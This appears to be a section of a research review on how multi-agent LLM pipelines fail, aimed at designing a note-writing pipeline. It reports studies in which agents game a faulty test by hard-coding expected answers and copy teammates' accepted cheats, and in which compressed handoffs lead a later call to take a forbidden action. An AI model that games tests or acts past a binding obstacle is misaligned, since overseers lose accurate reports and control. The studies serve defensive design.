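Handoff loss is hard to measure on real tasks because nobody knows what the sending agent understood. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by using 56 small text games whose rules are hidden from the player. The weakest of the six models reached the goal in 0.6% of rounds without the rules and in 95.8% when given them in 300 characters.

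In one version of the experiment, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a message of at most 300 characters. Every model learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what it gained from its own history as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

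Liu then varied the handoff to find the cause. When each new agent received the complete record, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did not itself cause it. When the message stayed at 300 characters but its writer could consult the records of all earlier rounds, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games most affected. The messages of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then contained 47% of a game's rules instead of 24%. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising a summary. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little.

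A note pipeline probably loses less, because it usually summarises only once or twice and the original pages remain available. Even so, Liu's result is another reason to give the writing call the original passages.

Conditions are especially easy to lose in handoffs between model calls. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, used invented office tasks in which one model call correctly found an obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sending a document. A second call wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action from it without seeing the full policy. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality, and the third call asked to send the document.

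When the handoff stated the obstacle in fixed fields, the third call never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs no longer treated the obstacle as binding, and 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action. When the handoff left the matter for someone else to settle, 76.7% of handoffs no longer treated the obstacle as binding, and 60.8% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Sun and colleagues designed these conditions to make the obstacle hard to preserve, and they simulated all the rounds of compression in a single response, so everyday rates are presumably lower.

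Their repairs are more useful to a designer. Adding a "stop" label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restating that approval was missing, without the label, left them at 73.4%. Mentioning thin evidence in the prose of a research summary may have as little effect on the writing call. A fixed field that means "do not write" should work better, and Young's writer already begins every answer with a similar status.

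Another repair left the damaged handoffs unchanged and added an instruction for the third call to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still faulty. Checking only the system's final actions would have missed these faults.

Qualifiers disappear in a similar way. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that handoff summaries tend to keep facts and drop the short phrases that limit their use, such as "for the scheduler only". *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, in which models were nearly five times as likely as people to generalise too broadly. In the Fauci example, a finding about adolescent boys could easily become one about young people. A later checker may miss the change because, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes,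 it often receives a polished answer without the doubts behind it.

The exaggeration can also begin in the source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on a few journals and found that, in some fields, the model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. When a paper is behind a paywall, a note writer often has only the abstract.

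### False statements that later steps accept

In one of Wang and colleagues' traces, an early mistake survived to the end. The question described a snooker match through conditions on the breaks, the loser and the referee. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking them all. It then used the year Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy the condition on the loser, although Zhao had won. It ran several searches about the referee but never reconsidered its choice of match. When models audited this trace, most flagged the confusion of winner and loser but missed the earlier choice that had caused it. A note writer that settles on the wrong event for an old photograph could fail in the same way.

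It is less clear how often this happens. Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps rested on something the product had invented earlier, but this figure leaves out errors that pass from one written claim to the next. They also describe a "domino effect", because a second analysis linked many later errors to earlier ones. That analysis links two claims when one follows logically from the other, which may only mean that the agent repeated itself.

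How a false statement reaches a model can matter more than its content. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a fabricated statement every time it came as a message from a fellow agent, but accepted the same statement when their own sub-agent returned it as a result. The harm grew as the sub-agent became weaker than the orchestrator and almost vanished when the two were equally strong. A pipeline that saves money by giving the research to a weaker model may have this problem. A visible source for the statement protected the capable models, but weaker ones accepted it anyway, so handoffs should at least include a source address for every claim.

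Later steps may also fail to check whether earlier ones found any substantial evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline that gave a confident probability for this reason. People can also put false statements on web pages to mislead the systems that read them.

### Checkers that share the writer's blind spots

The usual defence against errors is a checker, but a checker may make the same mistakes as the writer. Some support for this comes from tests in which models answer the same questions separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, reports that in one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. But that figure is a poor guide to how often a checker repeats the writer's mistakes, because a checker also sees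 the draft and often the evidence.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a more direct measurement, from a model that reviewed code written by copies of itself. Some of the code cheated by producing the exact answer that a faulty test expected, which the task's rules forbade. The reviewer approved one of 172 cheats. Sharing a model did no visible harm, presumably because the cheating was easy to see in the code. CITADEL's evaluator, which also ran on the writer's model, did worse with the report on Bitcoin. Nobody seems to have measured how often a note checker misses an error because it shares the writer's model.

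Adding more checkers doesn't settle whether a statement is correct, even if they all agree. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that a reader generally can't tell from two identical reports alone whether they are copies or independent confirmation. A pipeline that logs the page behind each statement can at least detect when three approvals rest on one article.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

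Detecting bad work may not stop its effects from spreading. This is the main subject of Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments, which involved 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

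In Vaid's study, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. In the experiment with a reviewer, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, which the reviewer had rejected in nearly every case.

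Agents in teams cheated 33% of the time even in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. Telling an agent how the checker decides can therefore be enough to make it cheat.

Other results limit how far this generalises. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Early warnings worked well. When nobody objected, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning and to 2 when two did. But once the cheat had been accepted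 in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid's tasks were all programming problems that no honest agent could pass, and nobody has run the experiment on notes. A comparable shortcut in note writing might be citing a page for its headline without opening it, if the link checker accepts any page that loads. Such a habit could spread through shared history, and a simple chain has little of that. EvoNote's growing memory has more, as would any writer that receives earlier successful notes as examples. Keeping rejected drafts out of later prompts seems sensible, although Vaid lists this as a question for future research.

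### Whether splitting caused the failure

Trace studies such as Cemri and colleagues' don't compare the multi-agent system with a single model call given the same budget. Several of the 14 failure types in that study, such as disobeying the task's requirements, could also happen to a model working alone, and a multi-agent trace can't show whether they would have. The share reported for each failure type also counts only errors that occurred, so it leaves out those that dividing the work prevented.

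In Tran and Kiela's matched runs, the single agent and the pipeline each answered some questions that the other missed. A study of only the pipeline's failures would have included the questions that only the single agent answered, but none of those that only the pipeline answered. Anchan and Sen cite an extreme case of multi-agent success, a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step puzzle without error by giving each step to fresh agents and putting it to a vote.

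Liu's experiment does have a control, a single agent with its full history that faced the same situations as the chain, so it shows that handoffs caused the loss in those games. The equivalent test for an individual failure is to change the suspected step and rerun the rest, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues.

The table applies these findings, along with failures from earlier sections, to a note pipeline. Most of the checks are inexpensive, but each can pass a bad note.

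| Failure | Stage where it starts | Sign that reveals it | Check against it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needed fact drops out | Summary of the evidence | The note is vaguer than the page it cites | Give the writing call the original passages | Facts on pages that the search never found |
| A qualifier disappears | Summary or drafting | The note is more certain or more general than the passage | Compare the draft's wording with the passage | Exaggeration in the source itself, such as an abstract |
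| The pipeline settles on the wrong event, person or photo | Claim analysis or choice of evidence | Some details of the post don't fit | Test every detail before drafting | Details that the post leaves out |
| Later steps accept a false statement | Research | Several steps repeat it with no new source | Attach an address to every statement and search again | False statements that several pages repeat |
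| The cited page doesn't support the note | Drafting or attaching links | The link opens, but the fact isn't there | Compare each sentence with the full page | Pages that are wrong, and pages that block the program |
| The checker shares the writer's mistake | Checking | It passes drafts that people later correct | Use a different model or a page that the writer lacked | False stories that both models learned |
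| Agents copy a shortcut | Any step that sees earlier work | Many drafts pass a check in the same odd way | Keep rejected drafts out of later prompts (untested) | Shortcuts that the checker accepted |
| The post needed no note | Decision to write | Raters choose "not needed" | Show the replies to the triage call | Jokes that the people replying also took literally |
| The output has the wrong format | Any step | The next program can't read it | Validate the output and retry | False content in the right format |
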